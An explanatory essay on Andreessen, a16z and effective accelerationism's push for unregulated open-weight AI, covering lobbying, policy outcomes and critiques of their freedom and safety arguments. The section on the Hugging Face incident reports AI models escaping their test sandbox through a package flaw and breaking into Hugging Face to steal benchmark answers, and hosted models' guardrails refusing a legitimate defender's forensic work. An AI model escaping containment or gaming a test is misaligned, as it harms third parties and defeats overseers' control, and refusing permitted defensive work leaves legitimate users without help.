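# Marc Andreessen, a16z and effective accelerationism on open-source AI

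## Who are Andreessen, a16z and the effective accelerationists, and what have they asked governments for?

Marc Andreessen is an American investor and former software engineer who has campaigned since 2023 for governments to leave freely available AI models alone. His venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, known as a16z, has taken the campaign to Washington, Sacramento and London. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a looser online movement that shares the cause. Its adherents believe technological progress, especially in AI, should go as fast as possible. Both groups argue that open models stop a few companies or governments from controlling AI, and that they are safer because many people can inspect them, repair them and use them for defense.

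### The people

Andreessen became known in 1993 as co-author of Mosaic, which Shin (2023), writing in Fortune, calls the first widely used web browser. He then co-founded Netscape, and in 2009 he and Ben Horowitz started a16z, which uses outside investors' money to buy stakes in young technology companies. The firm has backed Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which release models for anyone to download. It has also bought shares in OpenAI, which sells access to its best models without releasing them.

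Guillaume Verdon is a Canadian physicist who worked on quantum computing at Google before founding Extropic, a startup that designs chips that use the random thermal noise in their circuits to compute. In 2022, under the name "Beff Jezos" (a play on the name of Amazon's founder), he started effective accelerationism (e/acc) on Twitter with a few other pseudonymous posters. Forbes published his real name in December 2023.

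Andreessen and Verdon are linked mostly by public endorsement. Andreessen put "e/acc" in his Twitter profile, and in October 2023 he listed Verdon's Beff Jezos account among the "patron saints" of his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". Verdon argues from thermodynamics and the long-run growth of civilization, while Andreessen argues from markets and competition with China. E/acc has no office and little or no legislative program, whereas a16z employs lawyers and lobbyists who argue over clauses in bills. Nearly all the recorded requests to governments therefore come from a16z.

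### Open-weight, open-source and closed models

Training an AI model produces a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model, and most of the argument over open-source AI is about who gets the file.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, posted the weights of its R1 model in January 2025 under a permissive license but did not release the training data. An open-source model, in the strict sense, comes with its code, its weights and enough information about its training data for someone else to rebuild it. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, releases its OLMo models this way. A closed model's weights stay with its developer. Customers of Anthropic's Claude, which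 is closed, send text to servers that run the model and get text back.

In political debate "open source" usually means open-weight, and a16z uses it that way. In a footnote to *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, its head of AI policy and its chief legal officer write that they use "open" for a spectrum of approaches, some of which others would not count as open source (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026). A demand to protect "open source" therefore covers a company that publishes only its models' weights.

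### The five-point plan

Andreessen set out his position in June 2023 in "Why AI Will Save the World", a 7,000-word essay on the website of a16z. Most of it goes through five feared risks of AI. He rejects four of them (that AI will kill us, ruin society, take all the jobs or cause crippling inequality) and accepts the fifth, that AI will make it easier for bad people to do bad things. The essay ends with a plan in five points, which the scholar Alan Jacobs reproduced in full in a copy with his own, mostly hostile, notes in the margin:

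1. Big AI companies should build as fast and aggressively as they can, but governments should not let them achieve regulatory capture, meaning rules that shield established companies from competitors.
2. Startups should have the same freedom. They should face no government-protected incumbents and get no government assistance either.
3. Open-source AI should "freely proliferate" and compete with both. "There should be no regulatory barriers to open source whatsoever."
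4. Governments and companies should together use AI to strengthen society's defenses against people who misuse it, and against older problems such as disease and malnutrition.
5. The West should use its companies, scientists and governments to win "absolute global dominance" in AI, so that China does not.

The third point matters most here, and it is unusually absolute, with no size limit, no exception for dangerous capabilities and no review date. Andreessen's stated reason is that even where open models lose to commercial ones, students and people without money can still learn from and use the open ones.

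Andreessen took the plan to the US Senate on 24 October 2023, at the second of the closed AI Insight Forums held by Senator Chuck Schumer, then majority leader. The Office of Senator Chuck Schumer's *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists him among the guests, along with Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a group that builds open models, and Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO, the trade union federation. Eight days earlier, Andreessen had posted the manifesto, which Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) described as a bolder attack on technology regulation than Silicon Valley had heard for years.

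His written statement to the senators repeated the plan with at least one change. In the essay, big companies must not win a protected cartel "due to incorrect claims of AI risk", a phrase that The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?* also quoted. The Senate version calls the claims "speculative", a weaker charge because a claim that lacks proof might still be true. He also asked that open-source development stay unregulated, as he had in the essay, which ruled out any regulatory barrier. In 2023 a16z also told American and British lawmakers that recent advances had solved AI's "black box" problem, the difficulty of explaining why a model produces the output it does.

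### What a16z asked for and what governments did

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, six days after the forum. He required developers of the most powerful new models to report on their training and safety tests, and he asked the Commerce Department to study models with publicly available weights. The order mentioned "substantial benefits to innovation" from such models, but also security risks, such as users removing a model's safeguards. In November, Andreessen, Horowitz and a group of founders and researchers wrote to Biden to object. They argued that the order defined powerful models too broadly, so that duties meant for the largest companies would apply to small ones and to open-source developers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

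The Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published its study in July 2024, and its conclusions were largely what a16z wanted. The agency looked at marginal risk, the extra danger that releasing a model adds to what people could already do with existing tools. It concluded that the government should monitor open-weight models but not restrict them. Ramaswamy and Perault credit "the collective input" that the agency received rather than their own firm. They describe the finding as advice against restrictions "in the short term", which is fair, since the agency left later restrictions possible. In January 2025 another part of the Commerce Department left open-weight models out of a new rule on AI exports because it judged that their benefits "currently" outweighed the risks.

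Also in July 2024, Andreessen and Horowitz published "The Little Tech Agenda", using "Little Tech" to mean startups, as opposed to giants such as Google and Microsoft. The essay is more a statement of political intent than a list of bills. They called bad government policy the main threat to startups and promised to support politicians of either party who sided with them.

California was already debating SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the most expensive models guard against certain catastrophic misuses, including by people who later modified the model, and take reasonable care that a model's actions could be traced back to it. a16z opposed it. As Ramaswamy and Perault restate the firm's complaint, developers who give their weights away have little control over what others do with them, so duties that are burdensome for a closed developer may be close to impossible for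 an open one. Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, giving a different reason from a16z's. He objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings.

By July 2025 federal policy had gone from tolerating open models to promoting them. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan had a section on the need to "encourage open-source and open-weight AI". Here too, a16z's own Ramaswamy and Perault point to something other than the firm's lobbying. They say the release of DeepSeek's model convinced lawmakers that American open developers had to be able to compete.

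Their paper, published on 28 April 2026, is the fullest statement of what the firm now wants from Washington. Some of it is protection. They ask legislators to:

- punish harmful uses of AI and not the development of open models, with no liability for open developers when others misuse their work;
- put disclosure duties on whoever did the original training, since a developer who builds on someone else's model may not have the information;
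- avoid "bans in disguise", such as a duty to revoke licenses, which an open-source license does not allow;
- keep state laws from reaching developers in other states, and keep the traditional exemption for open source in export rules.

The two also want officials to speak up for open models and keep government purchasing open to them, and they want agencies to publish their own code and fund open research. They also propose a National AI Competitiveness Institute that would give researchers and startups affordable computing power, data and testing tools.

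Some of this seems inconsistent with Andreessen's 2023 plan, which said that startups should not receive government assistance, since subsidized computing is assistance. The demand for no regulatory barriers "whatsoever" has also softened slightly into a proposal about where disclosure duties should fall. The core request is still that no law should stop anyone from releasing a model.

### The letter of July 2026

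In April 2026 Ramaswamy and Perault wrote that nobody in Congress was calling for a ban on open source. Within three months the executive branch had revived the threat of a ban, this time on Chinese models.

Open-weight models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI had become cheap and good enough for many American companies to build on. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Moonshot's new Kimi model then revived the question of whether to restrict Chinese models. According to some headlines, Washington was considering a ban, but *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), citing Axios reporting from 20 July, describes officials looking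 for ways to discourage the use of Chinese models without an outright ban, through purchasing rules, regulatory pressure and security warnings.

In an appeal made public on 24 July, nearly 200 American startups urged Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight models, warning that a ban would kill hundreds of companies and hand the market to Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*). Nvidia published the letter that a16z signed, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the same day.

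The letter never mentions China. Its signers ask policymakers to expand access to computing power for startups and researchers, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also defend distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, as a widely used and legitimate technique, though they accept targeted legal action against unlawful copying. American officials and closed-model companies were accusing Chinese developers of such copying at the time. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) reads the whole letter as an attempt to prevent limits on open-weight models and calls the passage on distillation its one surprise.

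Andreessen Horowitz is on the original list of 25 signers, with Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face, the Linux Foundation and Y Combinator. So are Mistral, Black Forest Labs and Replit, all companies in which a16z has invested. Reports conflict on who else signed, mainly because the list kept growing:

- OpenAI was not among the 25. James (2026), in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, noted its absence on the first day, along with Google's and Anthropic's. It joined almost at once, "quietly" in the words of TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*.
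- Google had signed by 26 July, when the Chinese technology site behind IT之家's *谷歌、AMD、Cloudflare等公司加入，签署支持AI开源模型发展公开信组织增至50家* (2026) counted 50 names. At least one later report still listed Google as missing.
- Amazon was absent on 26 July but present by 2 August, when Willison put the total at 235.
- Anthropic did not sign. Three days after the letter it published its own position, in which it called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation and said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

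In June Trump signed an executive order under which companies would voluntarily give the government access to certain advanced models before release. On 4 August officials told the leading AI companies that the government would not safety-test open-weight models, according to Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (2026). *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the same exemption.

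Xinhua (新华网), China's state news agency, reported in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that American open-weight models were exempt from the White House's AI review, though the government might still review an open model later if its abilities jumped. The Shanghai outlet Guancha (观察者网), relaying Bloomberg, reported in *硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试* (2026) that Chinese open-weight models were exempt as well. The two accounts may well be compatible, because Xinhua described the scheme as covering only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, which would exclude all open models, wherever they came from. The White House did not plan to publish the framework, so its exact wording is hard to confirm.

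This was a setback for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had called for mandatory government reviews of open and closed models alike. a16z would have wanted this outcome, but none of these reports traces the decision to the letter or to any one of its signers. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whose office ran the meeting, said publicly around the same time that the government meant to support American open-source AI.

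Americans could still use Chinese models in mid-October 2026, although an exemption from testing had not settled whether that would continue. The administration had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), which also reports that Chinese models remained available. Congress was working on narrower limits. A House bill introduced on 1 October would bar federal agencies from buying or using Chinese models and software built on them. A clause in the Senate's defense bill would keep a long list of Chinese models out of the Defense Department, together with any model substantially derived from them by fine-tuning, merging or distillation. Neither had become law. If they pass, an American startup could still build its product on Kimi or DeepSeek but could not sell it to the government.

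## Why do they say that open AI protects freedom?

Andreessen, a16z and Verdon have offered three main reasons. They say open models stop a few companies from cornering the market and stop any central authority from steering AI. They also say that if the models are American, they stop China from setting the norms for everyone who builds on open models.

### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen's case about competition borrows an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle, who pointed out in 1983 that laws against selling alcohol on Sundays had two very different groups of supporters. Baptists backed them for moral reasons, and bootleggers backed them because they sold more when the legal shops closed. "Why AI Will Save the World" applies this idea to AI. Andreessen's Baptists are people who sincerely believe AI could cause a disaster. His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money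 if the government approved a handful of AI suppliers and kept everyone else out. He thinks the bootleggers usually win. His example is American banking law after 2008, when reformers set out to deal with banks that were "too big to fail" and the biggest banks ended up bigger.

The argument for open models then goes roughly like this:

1. Sincere alarm about AI produces demands for licenses, audits and liability.
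2. Large companies can afford to comply, and they have lobbyists to shape the rules. Startups and volunteer projects mostly can't and don't.
3. The rules therefore thin out the competition, especially open models, because a free download brings in no revenue to pay for compliance.
4. A few protected companies then decide what AI people may use and what it will tell them.
5. So governments should leave open models alone.

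Decent evidence supports the early steps. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested to the Senate in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing regime, which Ramaswamy and Perault list among the threats to open source. They also quote a 2024 study in which the Commerce Department expected open weights to "decentralize AI market control from a few large AI developers". They cite an estimate from economic research that switching from closed to open models in 2025 would have cut average prices by over 70% and saved consumers $25 billion.

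California's SB 1047 doesn't fit well with Andreessen's "bootlegger" argument that safety rules benefit big companies, because Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed the bill. Andreessen could reasonably answer that a company may want a license it helped to design and still fight a bill that exposes it to lawsuits. But then someone has to check the argument separately for each rule.

Critics also say a16z has a financial interest in open AI, because it makes money when startups do well, and startups do better when a key ingredient is free. Martin Casado, the partner in charge of its infrastructure investments, runs a $1.25 billion fund, according to 20VC's *Martin Casado on Anthropic vs OpenAI* (2025). The firm also spends on elections. In August 2025, a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a new group of political committees that started with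 more than $100 million in total commitments. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, an AI safety bill. Brockman is an odd partner for a firm that warns about a cartel of big AI companies, although a16z also owns shares in OpenAI. Verdon has a smaller financial stake through his company Extropic, which had raised about $14 million by late 2024, according to Reason's *Guillaume Verdon*.

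In Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI* (2023), the host, Ben Thompson, told Andreessen that he avoided interviewing venture capitalists because they tend to "talk their book", meaning promote their own investments. Andreessen replied sarcastically that Thompson's other guests were of course "pure as the driven snow". He added that he tries not to bring up specific companies, partly because regulators supervise his firm.

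The sarcastic answer is partly fair, since nearly everyone in this argument has something to gain. But it weakens the Baptists-and-bootleggers story as much as it protects a16z. Bootleggers profited from Prohibition, but heavy drinking still caused liver disease. Similarly, a licensing law could benefit OpenAI and also prevent a disaster, and a free market in models could benefit both a16z and everyone else. A motive is a reason to distrust claims that outsiders can't check, such as a company's account of what its unreleased model can do, but it isn't evidence about whether a particular rule would do more good than harm. Andreessen writes much the same in the essay, that attacking people's motives isn't enough and their arguments deserve an answer on their merits.

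### From thermodynamics to "no one should steer"

Verdon starts much further back than market competition. He set out the doctrine of e/acc in July 2022 under the name beff, in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of bullet points that runs from physics to politics. Condensed, the steps are:

1. Matter that receives energy from outside tends to rearrange itself so as to capture more of that energy and give it off as heat. The physicist Jeremy England calls this dissipative adaptation, and Verdon concludes that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter has become better at it.
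2. Life, intelligence, companies and markets are all stages of the same process. Capitalism is itself a form of intelligence, which moves resources to whatever helps civilization grow.
3. Adaptation needs variety. Here Verdon relies on a theorem of the biologist Ronald Fisher, which links the speed at which a population's average fitness rises to the variance in fitness among its members.
4. Central authorities can't supply this. They work from crude models and incomplete information, they are vulnerable to corruption at the top, and they suppress variety to make society easier to manage.
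5. So no central body should steer a technology like AI. People should let the system adapt, and speed it up.

The physics is not enough to support Verdon's argument. The result behind the word "exponentially" compares a process with the same process run backwards. A path that releases heat Q into surroundings at temperature T is e^(Q/kT) times as likely as its exact reverse, where k is Boltzmann's constant. This helps explain why eggs break and don't reassemble. It doesn't establish which of two different futures is more likely, such as a world that regulates AI or one that doesn't, because that also depends on other factors, including how easily the system can reach each state.

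Fisher's theorem assumes that each type in a population has a fixed growth rate f, and that its share of the population grows or shrinks according to how far f is above or below the average. A line of algebra shows that the average growth rate then rises at a speed equal to the variance of f. But "fitness" here only means success at multiplying, so antibiotic-resistant bacteria have high fitness. The calculation also assumes that when one type fails, the others carry on unharmed, which people who fear AI disasters deny.

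Even if the physics were right, step 5 would not follow. David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that facts about what *is* the case don't imply what people *ought* to do unless you also assume some value. Verdon writes that e/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe". A reader commenting under the notes imagined a doctor who declines to treat a patient's cancer because her body's nitrogen and phosphorus will be useful to younger organisms. The doctor may be right about the chemistry, but that doesn't justify letting the patient die.

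Verdon could reply by adding the missing value openly: more intelligence and a larger civilization are good. He comes close to this in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Guillaume Verdon*, recorded in December 2023, where he says that the laws of physics make a grander future statistically likely "and we can make it so". The argument then at least hangs together, but it persuades only people who share the value, and his version of it is an unusual one. The notes profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", so a future in which machines replace humans could count as a success. (The movement's founders have also said that they support work on aligning AI with human welfare, as The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* reports.)

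Verdon also treats freedom only as a means to an end. He wants people to be free to experiment because experiments help civilization adapt. If a dictatorship grew faster, it would be preferable under the principle, but he is betting that a dictatorship won't grow faster in the long run.

Only step 4 holds up, and it doesn't depend on thermodynamics. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no planner can gather the knowledge that millions of people hold about their own circumstances. This is a serious reason to doubt that a government agency could plan AI development, but a weaker reason to reject every rule, since banning one dangerous practice takes far less knowledge than planning the whole industry.

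### A "Second Amendment for AI"

Verdon's later case is more political and probably more persuasive to most readers. In a March 2023 conversation with Andreessen, transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), he was already accusing opponents of wanting "top down control". By December 2024 he was discussing a "Second Amendment for AI" with Reason, whose hosts described his company's goal as artificial general intelligence that no single corporation or government controls.

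The Second Amendment to the US Constitution protects the right to keep and bear arms, and one traditional defense of it is that an armed population can check a tyrannical state. The analogous argument for open AI is that governments and large companies will use AI to watch, persuade and outmaneuver people, and can cut off anyone inconvenient who relies on them for access to it. Keeping the weights on their own machines would protect people from losing that access.

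One objection is that dispersed power can threaten freedom too. Fridman asked Verdon whether someone could start a revolution from a basement with an army of convincing bots. Verdon agreed that this was technically possible and suggested some way of certifying that an account belongs to a human while keeping the person's name private. The idea is sensible, but somebody has to run the certification, or at least agree on it, so Verdon's proposal is a small concession to the people who want shared rules.

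Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a broader version of this objection while agreeing with much of what Verdon wants. In *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023), he answered Andreessen's manifesto by arguing that the direction of technology matters as well as its speed, and that maximizing profit will not automatically lead in the right one. He calls his alternative d/acc, where the "d" stands for defensive, decentralized or democratic. It means speeding up protective technologies more than harmful ones, and technologies that spread power more than those that concentrate it, according to *去中心化和民主的差异性防御加速(d/acc)在一年后怎么样了?* (Buterin, 2025), a Chinese translation of his follow-up post. His examples include open-source vaccines, cleaner indoor air and Community Notes, the system through which users of X add corrections to each other's posts.

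In *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration*, Buterin uses geography to link defense to freedom. He contrasts island powers, which could trade and be open-minded because the sea protected them, with the Mongolian steppe, where people had to conquer or be conquered. If attack is easy, spreading power around may just create more attackers.

Buterin and Verdon debated in a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), a podcast episode from 25 March that the firm reran on its main show in April as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). Both want technology to advance, both fear AI controlled by one company or state, and both favor open source as a protection against that. They disagree about whether anyone can direct technological progress. According to *Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI's Power Monopoly?*, an analysis from a cryptocurrency site, Verdon argues that broad, competitive progress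 spreads power faster than rules can concentrate it, and that pausing to build safeguards could let less scrupulous actors pull ahead. Buterin thinks people have to choose which technologies to advance.

Verdon claims that speed spreads power, but Buterin pointed out in an interview with 80,000 Hours that this depends on how AI capabilities grow. If every developer grows exponentially at the same rate, one that starts out twice as capable as another stays twice as capable. If the growth rate rises with capability, the lead widens. If, for example, each developer's growth is proportional to the square of its current capability, and two developers start at 2 and 1, the follower is at about 1.7 when the leader reaches 10, so a twofold lead has become sixfold. Open weights reduce this danger if the leader publishes its best model, but it has strong reasons not to.

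### Free weights and scarce chips

Using AI takes chips as well as weights, so a person with free weights and no chips has little power. According to the same cryptocurrency site, training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialized chips, which Nvidia mostly designs and the Taiwanese company TSMC mostly makes, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft own many of the largest clusters.

How much this hurts the freedom argument depends on whether the person wants to run a model or train one. Small open models run on a good laptop. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 670 gigabytes at one byte each. A top gaming graphics card has around 32 gigabytes of memory, so almost nobody can run the full model at home. But many companies can host it, and a user who dislikes one host can move to another. Once copies are out, the developer can't withdraw them or quietly change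 them. This gives users more freedom, even if they have to rent the hardware.

Users of open models still depend on a rich company or government to train and release them, and they have no say if it stops. Verdon told Fridman that when he left his job and moved back in with his parents, he bought "about 100K of GPUs". Even that sum wouldn't come close to paying for the training of a leading model. Part of his answer is his company, Extropic, which is trying to make AI hardware cheaper to run. a16z has asked for publicly subsidized computing power, a request that would make little sense if free weights were enough on their own.

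### China and the 80% figure

a16z's third reason concerns countries. Developers around the world will build on whichever open models are good and cheap, Ramaswamy and Perault argue, and the supplier of those models will influence "the incentives and norms embedded in the ecosystem". If the supplier is Chinese, they fear, so are the norms. The firm's page for a16z's *Ben Horowitz* (2026), a podcast episode on open-source AI, mentions how devices will interpret "everything from Tiananmen Square to free speech". The conclusion is that America has to produce the best open models itself.

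The firm has worried about this since at least October 2025, when Anjney Midha, then one of its partners, called open-source AI "China's game right now" at a conference (Nolan, 2025).

Ramaswamy and Perault of a16z support this worry with the statistic that 80% of developers building with open-source tools use Chinese ones. The figure appears to come from Casado, who told The Economist in August 2025, about entrepreneurs pitching to a16z, "I'd say there's an 80% chance they're using a Chinese open-source model". If so, it began as one investor's estimate about companies seeking money from one firm, rather than a survey of developers in general.

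The 80% figure has also changed meaning as people repeated it. VC Cafe's *Why Open Source AI From China Is Eating Silicon Valley's Lunch* presents it as up to 80% of all startups that pitch to a16z. Ramaswamy and Perault apply it only to those that use open models, which is more plausible because many startups pay for access to a closed model. If a quarter of startups build on open models and 80% of those choose a Chinese one, then 20% of all startups rely on Chinese models, rather than 80%.

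Better measurements show a smaller Chinese lead. VC Cafe quotes a study by MIT and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, in which new Chinese open models accounted for 17% of downloads over a year and American ones 15.8%. Ramaswamy and Perault report that Chinese open models reached 30% of "all AI usage" in some weeks of 2025. That number comes from a study with OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, so it leaves out everyone who uses ChatGPT directly.

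a16z's explanation for the lead is shakier than the lead itself. The blurb for a16z's *From Code Search to AI Agents* (2026) blames regulatory fear for killing American open-source development and describes US companies as silent since Meta's Llama 3. But OpenAI had released two open-weight models in August 2025, as Nolan reports, after DeepSeek's success led Altman to admit that his company had been "on the wrong side of history". Chinese competition seems to have moved OpenAI more than any change in the law did.

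The argument about norms is in tension with a16z's argument about competition. When a16z talks about competition, it presents open models as a way to escape the supplier's control, because anyone can modify them. When it talks about China, it says that open models carry their supplier's values. Both can be partly true. In early 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions that Chinese censorship had blocked, which the owner of a closed model could have prevented. Most users will never retrain a model, though, and a slant that nobody notices will remain. So a16z can fairly claim that suppliers of open models influence the defaults, but these suppliers largely give up the control over users that closed suppliers have.

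In July 2026, while Washington was considering what to do about Chinese models, Casado and Verdon each separated the defense of open source from the dispute over China. Wanting more of the good open models to be American is consistent with free proliferation, as long as it stays a preference. Someone can hold that preference, defend everybody's right to publish and download weights, and ask Congress to help pay for American models, which is roughly the position Ramaswamy and Perault take.

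Their position becomes inconsistent if separating the issues means accepting limits on Chinese weights. Andreessen's 2023 plan made no exception for foreign models, and a rule against downloading China's Kimi would plainly be one of the regulatory barriers it ruled out. a16z can at least point to the plan's demand that the West beat China, and admit that this goal sometimes conflicts with keeping open-source AI free of regulation. Verdon has less basis for accepting such limits. His founding notes attack surveillance in the style of the Chinese Communist Party, but a Chinese model running offline on an American's computer doesn't let Beijing see anything, and banning it would reduce the variety that he says progress depends on.

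## Why do they say that open AI is safer, and does the argument hold?

Andreessen, a16z and their allies combine at least four claims when they argue that open AI is safe. They say that many people can find and fix the flaws in an open model, and that defenders need the same tools as attackers. They also say that AI is just "math and code", which nobody can contain, so the law should punish misuse and not restrict development. Andreessen adds that AI has no goals of its own, which would mean that fears of human extinction are confused. These claims need separate evidence, and some hold up much better than others.

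### Many eyes

The idea that a product is safer when many people can inspect it comes from open-source software. The programmer Eric Raymond summed it up in the 1990s as "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Nvidia, a16z and the other signers of the July 2026 letter apply it to AI, writing that outsiders can examine open models, "identify vulnerabilities, develop safeguards, and improve them over time".

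Heartbleed, a bug in the free encryption library OpenSSL, shows how this works in software. The code didn't check whether a message was as long as the sender claimed, so a server could send back private data from its memory. The mistake was public for about two years before researchers found it in 2014, so making code public doesn't guarantee that someone will quickly notice a bug. But once they found it, any competent programmer could see what was wrong. The repair took a few lines, and anyone could check it.

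A language model has no equivalent of a faulty line of code. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, consists of 320 billion numbers, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and researchers can only partly work out what such numbers do. Outsiders find flaws mostly by trying out the model, and they can do that with closed models too, within limits. To fix a flaw, someone trains the model further and tests it again, but they can't be sure the flaw is gone.

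Reviewers also usually lack information about how a model was trained. In *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. The training data would be very useful to anyone looking for a deliberately planted flaw.

The biggest difference is that some people who have downloaded a flawed model will have reason to keep it. Server owners installed the Heartbleed patch because the bug put them at risk. Most users of a model that writes insecure code will likewise switch to a better version. But if the flaw is that the model helps criminals, they will keep the old copy. Nobody can withdraw it, and people who download a model can also remove its safeguards.

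Anyone could test GLM-5.3, for example, including a competitor. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, and that the same techniques failed against Claude. Outside testing therefore found a serious weakness about a month after the weights came out, but everyone who had downloaded the weights could keep using them.

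Access to weights does allow safety work that a closed service doesn't. Researchers can study the weights themselves, repeat an experiment on a version that the developer can't quietly change, and test a model without asking permission. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that some of its research needs open weights. Closed hosting can also limit testing. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined China's Kimi K3 shortly before its weights were due for release, and ran only some of their hacking tests because of how the model was hosted, according to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

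Having many people inspect a model therefore helps most with flaws that hurt its users, and much less with misuse, which is what critics of open weights mostly worry about.

### Defenders and the attack on Hugging Face

The letter's signers also argue that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability. One signer, the model-sharing company Hugging Face, had published what seemed to be a clear example eight days before the letter came out.

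Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an autonomous AI agent that broke into part of the company's systems, collected credentials and reached some internal datasets. Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own monitoring, which uses language models to sort through alerts. To work out what the agent had done, staff tried to give the attack records to leading models hosted by other companies. Those companies' guardrails blocked the requests, because attack commands look much the same whether they come from a victim or an attacker. Staff then ran GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model from Z.ai, on their own machines. They analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days, without sending sensitive data outside the company.

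Hugging Face credited GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, with the forensic analysis of the attack, not with detecting or stopping the intruder. In a popular version of the story, the model fought off the attack after American models refused to help. Hugging Face didn't say whose models it had tried first, but Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that they were American.

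On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the attackers were its own models. It had made GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model less likely to refuse hacking tasks, and was testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. The models had no direct internet access, but they got online through a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with packages. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in to get them.

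a16z and its allies can take a lot from this. A closed developer's models did the damage and an open model helped to clean up, a contrast that Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, also drew. Guardrails locked out a real defender at the worst possible moment, while the attacking models had most of theirs switched off.

Open weights aren't the only remedy, though. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a program that gives vetted defenders fuller access to its models. Anthropic ran a similar scheme, Project Glasswing, with its Claude Mythos Preview model, and Fasano and colleagues report that participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But a company has to apply to these schemes before it needs help and persuade the vendor that it is legitimate, and Hugging Face was admitted only after it had needed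 help. Still, OpenAI was able to deactivate the unreleased model, which it couldn't have done if thousands of people had downloaded it.

Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident, but added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

Dario Amodei of Anthropic disputes the general claim that open AI helps defenders more than attackers. In a statement Anthropic published on 27 July, he said he thought wide access to powerful models was at least as likely to help attackers more. He still called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also opposed banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, because legitimate American businesses are rarely the likely attackers.

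His example is biology. A capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with ordinary materials, while defending a population against it would take years even if all went well. In hacking, a defender with the same model can sometimes find and close a security hole first, but billions of people can't be protected from a new virus that quickly.

Amodei was partly answering a stronger claim than the letter makes. He objected to the idea that openness "necessarily" helps, whereas the letter's signers wrote that safety "may depend" on it and admitted that modified models are hard to trace. He also has a commercial interest in the debate, though Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes him as rejecting accusations that Anthropic wants to shield its closed models from competition.

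Amodei would settle the question through the mandatory reviews he has called for, which would test sufficiently capable models for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Weaker models from startups and universities would be exempt. Andreessen's 2023 plan rules out such reviews for open models. Amodei acknowledges that his proposal would work only if China's government joined in.

### The "category error"

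Andreessen thinks the fear that AI might turn on people by itself makes no sense. In "Why AI Will Save the World" he calls it "a profound category error", meaning that it gives a machine a property only living things can have. He argues that animals fight to survive because billions of years of evolution shaped them to. In his view, AI doesn't want anything and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster, because it didn't evolve and is code running on computers that people build, own and control.

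The argument's weak step is from "not alive" to "no goals". A chess program isn't alive and presumably doesn't want anything the way a person does, but it works toward checkmate and finds another route when its opponent blocks the first. A system with a goal in this limited sense can do harm even if it feels nothing.

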